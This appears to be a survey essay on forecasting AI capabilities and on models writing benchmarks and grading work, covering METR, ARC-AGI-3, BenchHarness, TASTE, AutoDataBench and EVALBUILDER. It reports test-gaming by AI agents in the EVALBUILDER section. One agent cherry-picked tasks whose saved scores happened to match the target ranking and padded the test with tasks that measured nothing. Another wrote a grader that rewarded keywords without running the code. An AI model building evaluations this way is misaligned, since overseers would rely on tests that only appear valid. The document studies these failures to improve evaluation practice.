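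This is the best evidence against the claim that a forecast needs past values, because people can rate a new question from the question itself, before any model attempts it. However, the questions came from common AI benchmarks, so each already had a definition of success. Someone could also rate how much reasoning a hard-to-specify task demands, but they would be predicting success on it before anyone had defined what success means.

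Newman's heading "We Cannot Predict What We Cannot Describe" is easier to defend than his broader claim. A description that clearly defines success can partly replace a test. Such a description is much easier to write for a coding benchmark than for planning a child's summer well.

### Running a new test on old models

Sources other than evaluations can also provide a record. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* combines forecasts based on time horizons, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up coding. It gives the speed-up the most weight, partly because its size at the point when AI automates coding is easier to predict than the time horizon or revenue. Revenue can be tracked without a benchmark, but it reflects everything a company sells, so it can't show whether models are getting better at a particular skill such as negotiation. The coding speed-up is more specific, but METR's trials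 showed that it is hard to measure.

Even if forecasters need an evaluation, they don't have to wait years to collect a record of results. METR published its time-horizon chart in 2025, but the chart starts with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. METR could include older models because they were still available. As long as developers keep old models available, forecasters can run a new test on them and have results covering several years of releases within a week.

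In August 2026 a researcher used this approach on a small AI research task, reproducing an experiment from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In the experiment, two programs debate which handwritten digit an image shows. One argues for the right answer and the other for a wrong one, and they take turns revealing single pixels to a judge. The judge is a small neural network that picks a winner based on only six pixels. To reproduce the experiment, a model has to train this judge and write the debating programs, which choose pixels by searching through possible sequences of moves.

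The researcher gave the task to 12 models spanning about three years of releases, with three attempts each, and checked every attempt against 14 requirements for a correct reproduction:

| Models | What their attempts looked like |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Started on the judge and soon got lost |
| GPT-3.5 | Defined the judge but made errors in training it or in the debate |
| GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | Got central parts wrong or left placeholders for the hard parts |
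| o1 | Built a real search and debate in one of three attempts |
| GPT-4.1, o3 | Mostly correct, with subtle errors |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 | Mostly reproduced the experiment, with GPT-5.6 succeeding in all three attempts |

One of the subtle errors was a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete.

If attempts are scored as pass or fail, almost all of them before GPT-5 fail, and the ability seems to arrive all at once. But the number of requirements met rises gradually from GPT-3.5 onwards. A forecaster who counted requirements met instead of passes in 2023 would have seen progress about three years before the latest models passed reliably.

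#### Emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about jumps of this kind. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described emergent abilities, which larger models have but small ones lack, and which nobody could predict by extrapolating from the small models. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. If a model adds two long numbers and gets one digit wrong, a score that requires the exact answer gives it no credit. When the score counts wrong digits instead, the same models improve steadily with size.

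A short calculation shows how a steady improvement can look like a jump. Suppose a model has the same chance of meeting each of the 14 requirements, and meeting one doesn't affect the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Requirements met on average | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 70% | 9.8 | 0.7% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 98% | 13.7 | 75% |

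If a model's chance of meeting each requirement rises from 50% to 80%, it meets over four more requirements on average, but its chance of meeting all of them stays below 5%. A rise from 80% to 98% adds only two and a half requirements on average but makes complete success common. With three attempts per model, a model at 80% or below would usually have no complete successes.

A forecaster can therefore use partial credit to see that progress is under way. To predict when that progress becomes useful, they also need to know how many requirements a useful result must meet and how reliably the model must meet them. A model that meets 13 of 14 requirements may still produce a worthless experiment if the remaining error is the missing minus sign.

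The debate experiment is also a single task with 36 attempts in total. The method had been public since 2018, so anybody could have listed its requirements before the first of these models came out. Later models may also have seen the paper, or code based on it, in training. No list of requirements exists for research that nobody has done yet, so a grader could give partial credit only by judging whether an unfinished idea is heading in a good direction, which is hard to specify.

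The researcher also suggested that whether a task seems checkable depends partly on the models attempting it. In 2023, the attempts were so far from correct that a check would have rewarded almost nothing, and people might have concluded that the task was unsuitable for training. Once models could produce partial solutions, the same 14 requirements separated good attempts from bad ones. Some work that people now call impossible to test may also seem testable once models improve, though we can't tell from one example how much.

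### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a hard case for both sides of the argument. The ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026 as the third in a series of tests of how efficiently AI can acquire new skills. It consists of turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal of each game by exploring. People can solve all of them. The score depends on whether a player finishes and how many actions they need.

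When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored about 0.5% on it, while the best score on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, was 84.6%. By early September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the setup ARC Prize uses to compare models from different developers.

People who think a capability can't be forecast before it has a test can cite the new test's launch score of 0.5%. The score on ARC-AGI-2, which came from the same organisation and had a similar aim, was 84.6%, so anyone who assumed that related tests have related scores would have forecast a much higher number. How badly models would do at exploring an unfamiliar game could not have been predicted from earlier results.

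But the low score was also partly due to how people design benchmarks. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the aim of the series as measuring the remaining gap between AI and human abilities. Designers who look for tasks that models can't do yet will find ones with low scores. A forecaster who knew this should have expected a low first score, whatever the results on ARC-AGI-2. The first score on a new benchmark is also a poor guide to how models do on untested work in general, because nobody picked that work for being difficult.

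People who think forecasting is possible can cite the later scores. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in late July, about four months after launch, which gave forecasters a second value. Extending a straight line through the two values for another six weeks gives about 40%. Assuming instead that the odds of success keep growing at the same rate gives about two thirds, close to Astra's actual 62.7%. Four months of data were enough for a good forecast, but only with the right scale, and the calculation is easy to get right in hindsight. The first value was also so close to zero that a small error in it would considerably change the estimated growth in the odds.

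Neither side can say how much of the rise would have happened without the test, because developers could work on ARC-AGI-3 directly once it existed. OpenAI was paying attention to the benchmark, since it published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) in July.

#### How much depended on the setup

OpenAI's complaint was about elicitation. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official setup, which, The Decoder reports, discarded the model's reasoning after each action. In its own run, OpenAI kept the reasoning between steps and had older material summarised when the conversation got too long. ARC Prize replied that its official scores use a standard approach, without developer-specific settings, so that comparisons are fair.

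In September ARC Prize reported both kinds of result for Astra:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Setup with OpenAI's own features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort, Astra beat its best score in the standard setup by 34 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although they came from different setups. In the standard setup, the score rose from Sol's 7.8% to Astra's 62.7%, which is still a very large increase.

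With a setup that let them keep their reasoning between steps, the models of March 2026 might also have scored well above 0.5% at launch, and the contrast with ARC-AGI-2 would have been smaller. Part of what nobody could forecast may therefore have been the effect of the setup. A forecast of "the ARC-AGI-3 score in September" would have had to specify the setup too, because Astra's two scores were 37 points apart.

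Even ARC Prize, which designed the games, mispredicted how models would play them. Before launch, it expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. With OpenAI's features and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize now describes a nearly all-or-nothing pattern in which a leading model, once it understands how a game works, usually plays about as efficiently as a person. If an ability arrives this abruptly, progress won't look gradual even on a test that gives partial credit.

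### When a test exists and the forecast still fails

METR's suite had a long record, and forecasters relied on it more than on any other test, but its measurements became unreliable for time horizons above 16 hours because models had few tasks left to fail. Each additional six percentage points in the share of tasks a model completes corresponds to roughly one doubling of its time horizon, so a model that completes 88% of the tasks has room for only about two more doublings before it completes them all.

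Near that limit, the estimate depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. If METR had counted every short task that Claude Opus 4.6 failed as a success, the model's estimated horizon would have fallen by about a quarter. This absurd result comes from fitting one curve to all the tasks. With no failures on short tasks, the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. METR's longer tasks from November 2026 raise the limit, but models will reach the end of those too.

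Forecasters have also been wrong about tests that still worked. Expert panels have underestimated how well models would score on named benchmarks, as Cotra did with the time horizon. Forecasts can also be too high. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a forecast that a model would reach 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, by the end of 2025, but the best score was 37.2%. That forecast came from one person on social media, so it is weak evidence about experts, but it is a reason not to correct every forecast upwards.

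Some of these errors come from changes that past scores couldn't reveal. Epoch AI compared several possible curves for AI progress by how well each predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. This is a good way to choose between curves, but it works only if future progress follows one of them. Epoch attributes the recent acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Someone extrapolating from earlier scores would have had no reason to predict that change.

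Lun Wang made a more general version of this point in May 2026, arguing that tests are built on the assumption that the next model will resemble the last. BenchPress, for example, predicted the newest third of models less accurately when it learned from the oldest third than when it learned from the middle third. ARC Prize's standard setup likewise worked better for models that could keep what they needed in written notes than for models designed to retain their hidden reasoning. If Wang is right, forecasts from tests will be least reliable when a new kind of model arrives, which is also when people most want to know what it can do.

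A test can settle who was right, however good or bad the predictions were. In January 2026 Cotra also predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. No benchmark measures this, but she could make the forecast by judging how good models were at mathematics and what such journals accept. After AI produced a series of new theorems, she decided that the prediction had clearly failed. But when she returned to it in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026*, she found the result more ambiguous than she had assumed.

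## Models as writers of tests

Forecasters can run a new test on old models within a week, but writing the test usually takes much longer. For example, maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task. If models could write good tests, evaluators could cover more kinds of work and replace saturated benchmarks sooner.

Building a test takes five steps, and models now do some of the work in each. The example here is a test of customer service at an airline:

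| Step | In the example | What models do |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what to measure | Whether an agent can change bookings within the airline's rules | Break a person's request down into narrower skills |
| Write the tasks | A customer wants to cancel one flight and book another | Write nearly all of the text |
| Build the environment | A database of flights, and tools to search and change it | Add records to an existing environment, or write a small new one |
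| Write the grader | A program that compares the final database with the correct one | Write answer keys and checks, which are often faulty |
| Set the difficulty | Some agents should pass and others fail | Make tasks harder, but rarely hit a chosen level |

### From filtering questions to writing them

Early on, models helped only with the last step of writing a test, which was producing the wrong answers. In HellaSwag, a 2019 benchmark by Zellers and colleagues, the test-taker reads the start of an everyday scene and picks the real ending from four. A language model wrote the wrong endings. A procedure called adversarial filtering then replaced those that a second model could easily detect, until it could no longer reliably tell the remaining ones from real endings. People answered more than 95% of the questions correctly, while the best models of the time stayed below 48%. By 2023 GPT-4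 had reached about 95%.

In 2022 Perez and colleagues had models write whole questions. To test for a trait, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, they asked a model for statements that somebody with the trait would accept or reject. Another model filtered out the poor ones. This produced 154 sets of questions, and crowdworkers agreed with 90% to 100% of the labels saying which answer fit the trait. But these questions tested for tendencies, so the model didn't have to write hard problems.

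AutoBencher (Li and colleagues, 2024) also searches for difficult questions. A model looks for topics on which other models do badly and writes questions about them from documents it retrieves. *AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models made 22% more errors on these questions than on existing benchmarks. The model writing the questions can ask about facts it doesn't know, because it can see the document and the model being tested can't.

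### From a request to a finished benchmark

More recent systems attempt all five steps. *Benchmark Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchHarness, a set of cooperating agents that turns a short request into a benchmark. Using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, BenchHarness built 16 benchmarks of 200 questions each, involving text, images and sound.

One request was for a test of whether models can recognise an animal in a picture and reason from what they know about it. BenchHarness handled it in stages:

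1. A design agent split the request into two skills, one about the history of breeds and one about the ecology of species.
2. A grounding agent searched existing datasets for usable material, looked at samples and outlined how to use them.
3. An allocation agent decided how many questions to make from each dataset.
4. For each picture, an executor considered two or three ideas, looked up facts on the web if it needed them, and wrote a question with an answer.
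5. A reviewer checked the draft, the executor could repair it once, and a final review accepted or rejected it.

One picture showed a German Shepherd, and the dataset supplied the breed's name. The executor looked up the breed's history and found that these dogs used to keep flocks within their grazing land. It then wrote a question about a dog and human handlers who share the herding. The test-taker has to choose the change of duties that would take away the breed's traditional role but still leave the dog useful work. The test-taker sees the picture without the breed's name, so it has to recognise the breed and know its history.

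After the first version of a benchmark is finished, BenchHarness can test a model on it, study the wrong answers and write new questions with similar traps. Fourteen of the 16 benchmarks went through one or two rounds of this.

The questions were mostly sound. For each benchmark, two people reviewed 50 questions and judged that 99.6% needed the requested ability. People also checked every reference answer and accepted 98.2%, which compares well with audits of some published benchmarks. However, GPT-6.1 Sol helped with this check, so reviewers may have missed errors that it made both when writing an answer and when checking it.

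BenchHarness's stages make the questions fit the request better. Xiong and colleagues had four models build three of the benchmarks, both with BenchHarness and as single agents with the same tools. Model judges scored this fit at 92 out of 100 with BenchHarness and 78 without it.

The new questions were also harder than their sources. On six benchmarks that allowed a direct comparison, models scored 80% to 100% on the original tasks and 6 to 73 points lower on the new ones.

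BenchHarness therefore makes it easy to test more topics, but it does less to expand the kinds of work evaluators can measure. The design agent can choose only answer formats that are easy to check, such as yes or no, a label or one of several options, and its instructions favour multiple choice. A request for a test of how doctors weigh evidence between competing diagnoses produced a set of questions with known answers. It is still unclear whether a model that picks the right option would also reason well about a real patient, and people still have to decide which abilities are worth testing.

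### Tasks the writer can't solve

A model can write a test for models better than itself, because it is often much easier to create a problem together with its answer than to find the answer afterwards. For example, anyone can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors. Similarly, a model can plant a bug in a working program and ask for a fix, with the original program as the answer.

*A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to customer service. It extends τ²-Bench, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and uses tools to search and change a database. A program grades the agent by comparing the final database with the correct one. TASTE starts with the tool calls, whereas people who write such tasks usually invent a story first and then work out which tool calls it requires.

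#### Choosing the steps

A simple statistical program proposes sequences of up to 15 tools, choosing each tool based on the previous two. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judges whether each sequence could solve a realistic request. The program keeps separate counts for plausible and implausible sequences and favours steps that are more common in the plausible ones.

Suppose that after a certain pair of steps, sending a refund certificate comes next in 30% of plausible sequences and 10% of implausible ones. Changing the booking comes next in 1% of plausible sequences and 40% of implausible ones, because the booking has just been cancelled. The ratios of plausible to implausible are 3 and 0.025, so in the simplest version the program picks the certificate 120 times as often.

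Only 6.7% of random sequences were plausible, but the trained program raised the share to 86.7%. TASTE then groups 2,000 sequences by similarity and takes a typical one from each group, so that the tasks differ.

#### Writing and checking the task

Gemini 3 Flash writes a customer's story that fits the sequence, along with the database records it needs. A program runs the sequence and saves the resulting database as the answer key.

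Next, TASTE checks that the task is solvable. Gemini 3 Flash attempts it with hints, which are the correct tool calls in random order with some details missing. A hint might show that the solution includes sending a certificate, but not the recipient or the amount. If the model still fails, TASTE rewrites the task or tries another sequence.

Finally, the stronger Gemini 3 Pro makes the task more difficult. It may make the customer vague or have them give wrong information, and it may add decoys to the database, such as an otherwise suitable flight with no seats left. The correct sequence stays the same, so the answer key should remain valid. TASTE also repeats the solvability check.

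The 278 tasks cost $725 in total, or about $2.60 each. When Gemini 3 Flash also played the customer, it solved 34% of the new airline tasks and 44% of the new retail tasks, compared with 72% and 88% of the originals. The same model had written the basic version of each task. It knew the correct sequence of steps when writing a task, but had only the customer's messages and the airline's rules when solving it.

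The new tasks are harder partly because they are longer. The correct sequence for a new airline task averages about 11 steps, compared with fewer than three in the original benchmark. A lower score on the new tasks therefore doesn't show that they require a different ability.

#### How good the solvability check is

Keren and colleagues tried the check on original tasks that other researchers had already corrected, so they knew which ones were faulty. All of the airline tasks that passed were valid, as were 97% of the retail tasks that passed. But only 17 of the 136 tasks were faulty to begin with, and the percentages imply that about two of these passed. The check also rejected roughly a fifth of the valid tasks.

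Newly generated tasks could be faulty much more often. If half were, the same check would let through about one faulty task for every seven valid ones. Keren and colleagues also examined the 15 new tasks that no agent had solved, where faults were most likely, and found them all valid, which is better evidence that the final set is sound.

By working backwards from an answer to a question, a model can write tests that are too hard for it to solve. This method only works for tasks that are already easy to verify. It doesn't work for choosing a research direction, because the writer can't set the answer in advance.

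### Hitting a useful difficulty

AutoDataBench, by Luo and colleagues, measures how well agents write tasks for training another model. Developers usually want training tasks that the model solves only some of the time. AutoDataBench scores each task without training a model on it.

Four roles are involved:

- The target model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is the one that the new tasks are meant to improve. It attempts each of 24 existing tasks six times.
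- The analyst, Claude Opus 5, reads those attempts and lists typical behaviours, about five per task. One example is settling a conflict between two sources by their dates without reading which one overrides the other.
- The author is the agent being tested. It sees the original task and the attempts but not the list, and has 45 minutes to write one new task with its own environment and grader. It can try out drafts on the target model.
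- The judge, also Claude Opus 5, looks for defects and checks which of the listed behaviours the new task brought out when the target model attempted it.

The score is a product of three numbers:

score = gate × difficulty × quality

The gate is 0 if the task has any of eight serious defects, such as a grader that accepts wrong answers, and 1 otherwise. Merely changing the names and numbers in the original task also counts as a defect. Difficulty is 1 if the target model solves the new task in one to four of its six attempts, and 0 otherwise. Quality depends on how many of the listed behaviours the task brings out, and bringing out 60% of them, rounded up, earns full marks.

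Suppose the list has five behaviours, so three are enough for full marks. A new task has no defects, the target model solves it in two of six attempts, and it brings out two of the behaviours. Its score is 1 × 1 × 2/3, or 0.67. If the target model had solved it in all six attempts, the score would be 0.

None of the five agents averaged as much as 0.20:

| Author | Tasks at a useful difficulty | Share of those without defects | Average quality of the rest | Score | Cost per usable task |
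|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 21.3% | 90% | 0.97 | 0.184 | $11.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21.3% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.177 | $27.69 |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 14.6% | 100% | 0.95 | 0.139 | $10.49 |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.7% | 90% | 0.70 | 0.130 | $18.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 25.0% | 42% | 0.93 | 0.097 | $4.81 |

Most of the unusable tasks were the wrong difficulty. The agents were good at finding the target model's weaknesses and writing tasks around them, but 75% to 85% of their tasks were too easy or too hard. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was writing tasks to test itself, hit the right difficulty most often, but seven of its 12 tasks at that difficulty had a disqualifying defect. Staying close to the original task makes the difficulty easier to predict, but it also makes the judge more likely to reject the result as a copy.

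Chance also lowers the agents' scores. If the target model has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt, it will still solve it zero, five or six times out of six an eighth of the time. A perfect author would therefore lose some points, but far less than 75%.

The agents' working habits probably matter more. All five made several of the same mistakes, although Luo and colleagues didn't count how often. Sometimes an agent ran the target model once, made a large change and submitted the result without testing it again. At other times it added a condition that made the task hard, then explained the condition in the instructions to be fair to the solver, which made the task easy again. The agents also added steps or tightened tolerances instead of requiring more judgement.

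One of Kimi K3's successful tasks shows what the agents were aiming for. In the original task, the target model had to find one customer's email and post a summary, which it did in all six attempts. In Kimi K3's version, it had to work out from ten alert emails which serious incidents were still open. This required noticing that some later emails closed earlier incidents, and the target model succeeded only twice.

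#### Four times as long

With 180 minutes for each task, Kimi K3's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, and the share of its tasks that were usable rose from 19% to about 60%. The agent also ran at its maximum reasoning effort in the longer trial, so the improvement can't be attributed to time alone. More time probably helped, because the only way to learn how difficult a draft is is to run the target model on it, which takes time.

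The cost per usable task hardly changed, at $12.62 compared with $11.88. Many short sessions could therefore produce about as many good tasks as a few long ones for the same money, provided someone can discard the bad tasks.

AutoDataBench probably underestimates how well these agents would write evaluations, because it gives zero to any task that the target model never solves. In an evaluation, such a task can be valuable if it is solvable, because it leaves room to measure better models. On the other hand, an evaluation has to represent some kind of work, and AutoDataBench doesn't score whether the tasks do.

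### A cheap test in place of an expensive one

A test can consist entirely of valid tasks and still rank models wrongly. *EVALBUILDER* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking agents to imitate an expensive benchmark, either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench 2.1, which consists of 89 tasks done by typing commands into a computer. Each agent had up to 16 hours to write about 50 new tasks and a grader, with the aim of producing a cheap test that would rank models in the same order as the original.

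The test had to rank ten models. While building it, the agent could see the expensive benchmark's results for seven of them and try its questions on those seven. It had no access to the other three, the held-out models. Zhu and colleagues then collected new answers from all ten.

They measured success mainly by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that the cheap test puts in the same order as the expensive one. Suppose four models score as follows:

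| Model | Expensive benchmark | Cheap test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 65% |
| B | 60% | 68% |
| C | 50% | 50% |
| D | 40% | 30% |

Four models make six pairs. The cheap test gets the order of A and B wrong and the other five right, so its pairwise accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. Guessing would give 50% on average. Pairs that tie on the expensive benchmark don't count, and a tie on the cheap test counts as an error.

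The results were poor. The columns for held-out models include every pair with at least one held-out model:

| Agent that built the test | Terminal-Bench, visible models | Terminal-Bench, held-out models | SWE-bench, visible models | SWE-bench, held-out models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62% | 75% | 50% | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52% | 42% | 55% | 68% |
| GLM-5.2 | 38% | 58% | 55% | 59% |
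| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 58% | 70% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 57% | 33% | 55% | 32% |

Across the ten tests, pairwise accuracy averaged 53% for all pairs and 51% for pairs that included a held-out model. The best test, written by Claude Opus 4.7, ordered 31 of 45 pairs correctly. Each agent built only one test per benchmark, so the differences between agents may be partly due to luck.

Existing benchmarks seem to predict each other better than this. The average correlation of 0.79 between 12 benchmarks would correspond to a pairwise accuracy of about 79% if scores followed a bell curve. But that correlation came from a much more varied set of models. The ten models here were all fairly strong, and the expensive benchmarks themselves can't reliably rank models of similar ability. On a benchmark with 89 tasks, a score of 60% has a standard error of about five points.

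#### Why the tests looked better than they were

The agents' tests often appeared to work well during construction. DeepSeek V4 Flash's test for SWE-bench ordered 90% of the visible pairs correctly on the answers the agent had saved, but 55% when Zhu and colleagues collected new answers from the same models.

The agent had written many tasks and picked nine on which the saved scores matched the ranking it wanted. With so many tasks to choose from, some combination was likely to match by chance. Nine tasks were too few to submit, so the agent added 31 that gave every visible model the same score, which brought the test to 40 tasks without changing the ranking.

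The grader GPT-5.4 wrote for SWE-bench checked answers for keywords, signs of code and a certain length, but never ran the code. When Zhu and colleagues submitted irrelevant padding, the right keywords and a function that did nothing, it gave high scores. In the test GPT-5.4 wrote for Terminal-Bench, some tasks had a sensible question and a reference answer but no grading rule. One task was to write a function that merges overlapping intervals, and every model scored 0.1 on it.

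Claude Opus 4.7 worked more carefully over ten rounds. It found mistakes in its own answer keys, replaced puzzles with debugging tasks and went back to earlier versions when a change didn't help. Its accuracy on visible pairs rose from 35% to 80% with saved answers, but was only 50% with new ones.

Some of these agents already have successors, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, which may do better. Still, the failures show that a model-written test needs three checks. Scoring new answers from the same models checks whether the test fits more than one set of saved answers. Scoring held-out models checks whether the ranking extends beyond the models the builder saw. Scoring deliberately bad answers checks whether the grader rewards keywords.

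Forecasting depends on models' scores as well as their ranking. On six of the ten tests, the differences between models' scores were less than half as large as on the expensive benchmark. A forecaster who extrapolated from one of these tests would greatly underestimate how fast models were improving.

### Whether a test favours the model that wrote it

A model could have an advantage on its own test for several reasons. Its questions may mainly cover topics it handles well, or use wording that it interprets more accurately than other models do. If it gets an answer wrong when writing the key, it may make the same mistake when taking the test and get credit for it. A separate problem is that a model that also grades the answers may give its own higher scores than they deserve.

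GPT-6.1 Sol, which built the BenchHarness tests, had or shared the highest score on six of the seven tests that combine images and text. It averaged 95.4%, compared with 91.9% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 91.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Sol. The tests appear to favour the model that built them, but GPT-6.1 Sol may also have scored higher because it is the better model.

One result shows that a model can score higher by sharing the answer key's mistakes. Human reviewers rejected seven of the 200 items in the geography benchmark, but GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote the items, was marked wrong on only three. Unless Xiong and colleagues corrected the items first, it must have matched the key on at least four of the faulty ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash was also marked wrong on only three, so the benefit wasn't limited to the model that wrote the test.

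Separating favouritism from ability would require two models to each write a test and take both. Suppose model A scores 95% on its own test and 88% on B's, while B scores 90% on A's test and 91% on its own. A does 7 points better on its own test than on B's, which could be because A's test is easier, but B does 1 point worse on A's test than on its own. Together, the models gain 8 points from taking their own tests, or an average of 4 each. Xiong and colleagues had four models build the same three benchmarks, which would have suited this comparison, but they used the benchmarks to compare question quality.

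TASTE provides a rougher check. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the basic tasks, and TASTE kept only those that Gemini 3 Flash could solve with hints, which should have favoured that model. With Gemini 3 Flash as the customer, its own score fell from 72% on the original airline tasks to 34% on the new ones, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 57% to 49%. When GPT-5.2 played the customer, Gemini 3 Flash did better, scoring 56% to GPT-5.2's 34%. The choice of customer model evidently mattered a lot, so any advantage from writing the tasks is hard to see.

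The evidence is too weak to say how much of an advantage models have on tests they wrote. Evaluators can reduce the risk of such an advantage by having several models each write part of a test and reporting each model's score on the parts it didn't write.

#### Tests made hard for one model

Filtering can have the opposite effect. Suppose models A and B each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and B also misses 200 of the 300 questions that A misses. If an evaluator keeps only A's 300 failures, A scores 0% and B scores 33%, although they are equally good. A would score slightly higher on a second attempt if some of its failures were bad luck.

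In 2021, Phang and colleagues filtered existing tests with 18 models. Stronger filtering models made the tests harder for all the models, but the models' ranking depended heavily on which one did the filtering. Filtering also kept more of the questions whose answers people disagreed about. In smaller experiments with questions that people had written to fool a particular model, that model's score dropped the most.

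BenchHarness uses a milder method, writing new questions based on one model's mistakes rather than just keeping the questions that model failed. For the image tests, that model was Qwen3.8-27B. It beat the next-best open model in its family by an average of about 8 points on the four tests with one round of feedback, but by only half a point on the three with two rounds. This would be consistent with the feedback making the tests unfair to Qwen. In the tests with sound, however, the model used for feedback had a larger lead on tests with two rounds than on those with one. The tests also covered different subjects, so the number of rounds may have nothing to do with either pattern.

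Evaluators who only want to compare models can leave out the one they used for filtering. Leaving it out is harder for forecasters, because the filtering model is often the best one available when the test is written, and its score becomes the first point on the trend line. If B in the example came out six months after A, the chart would show a rise from 0% to 33% between two equally capable models.

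## Models as graders of work that has no answer key

A program can grade most model-written tests against an answer key, but a legal memo or a research plan has no key. To score such work, evaluators usually write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a language model mark the work against each one. Researchers call a model in this role a model judge.

### From criteria to a score

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, made rubrics for thousands of research plans. One plan had to describe a system that automatically improves the documentation language models rely on when they use software tools. The example below simplifies four criteria from its rubric and adds one for a fault. The weights and marks are made up:

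| Criterion | Weight | Judge's mark | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs no manual work | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Revises the documentation based on how models fare with the tools | 3 | Met | 3 |
| Tries a wide range of uses for each tool | 2 | Not met | 0 |
| Has a rule for when to stop revising | 1 | Met | 1 |
| Fault: contains unnecessary steps | 1 | Present | 0 |

The plan earns 7 of 10 points, or 0.7. A fault earns its points by being absent, so without the unnecessary steps the plan would score 0.8. The general rule, which Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use to train models, is

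score = (Σ *w* · *g* for good properties + Σ *w* · (1 − *g*) for faults) / Σ *w*

where *w* is a criterion's weight and *g* is 1 if the judge finds the property in the work and 0 if it doesn't.

Long tasks need longer rubrics. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) had agents reproduce 20 AI research papers from scratch and graded the attempts on 8,316 criteria. Each rubric is a tree in which the judge marks only the smallest requirements, and every larger requirement gets the weighted average of its parts' scores. If a paper has two main results with weights of 2 and 1, and an attempt scores 80% on the first and 20% on the second, its total is (2 × 80 + 20)/3, or 60%. Like the 14 requirements for reproducing the debate experiment, the tree gives credit for partial progress.

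An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt at a PaperBench task, while a judge based on OpenAI's o3-mini can grade it for about $66. But each rubric took weeks to write, with help from one of the replicated paper's authors, and the judge doesn't reduce that work.

### Checking a judge against experts

Researchers validate a model judge by having it grade work that experts have also graded. Experts sometimes disagree with each other, so researchers usually check whether the judge agrees with experts as often as experts agree with one another.

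Agreement between experts can be a low standard, as it is in HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), physicians disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases about whether an answer met a criterion. They passed answers 77% of the time, and two people passing answers at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases.

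Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *a* is the actual agreement and *c* is the agreement expected by chance,

κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. If we assume two graders per HealthBench case, which is the median, the physicians' kappa is only about 0.36.

The best-known comparison of a model judge with experts is in *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which collected office tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compared models' work with a human expert's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. An automated grader based on GPT-5 made the same comparisons, without a rubric. It agreed with the professionals 65.7% of the time, while they agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Guessing would give 50% agreement, so the grader got about three quarters of the way from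 chance to the experts' level. These figures exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader couldn't grade reliably.

To test model judges for PaperBench, Starace and colleagues graded several attempts by hand and treated those grades as correct. They scored each judge by F1, which combines the share of its passes that are right with the share of true passes it finds. The judge based on o3-mini scored 0.83, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for random grades.

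Judges from 2026 do about as well or somewhat better, depending on the work:

- In *LexRubric* (2026), Qwen3.6-27B agreed with three legal experts on 79.4% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.59.
- *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with trained annotators on 95.4% of 3,864 clinical criteria. All the answers came from one model, and the figure doesn't correct for chance.
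- Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria in each field. All three had F1 scores of 79 to 81 out of 100, which is in the range reported for experts compared with each other. The much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 74 to 76.

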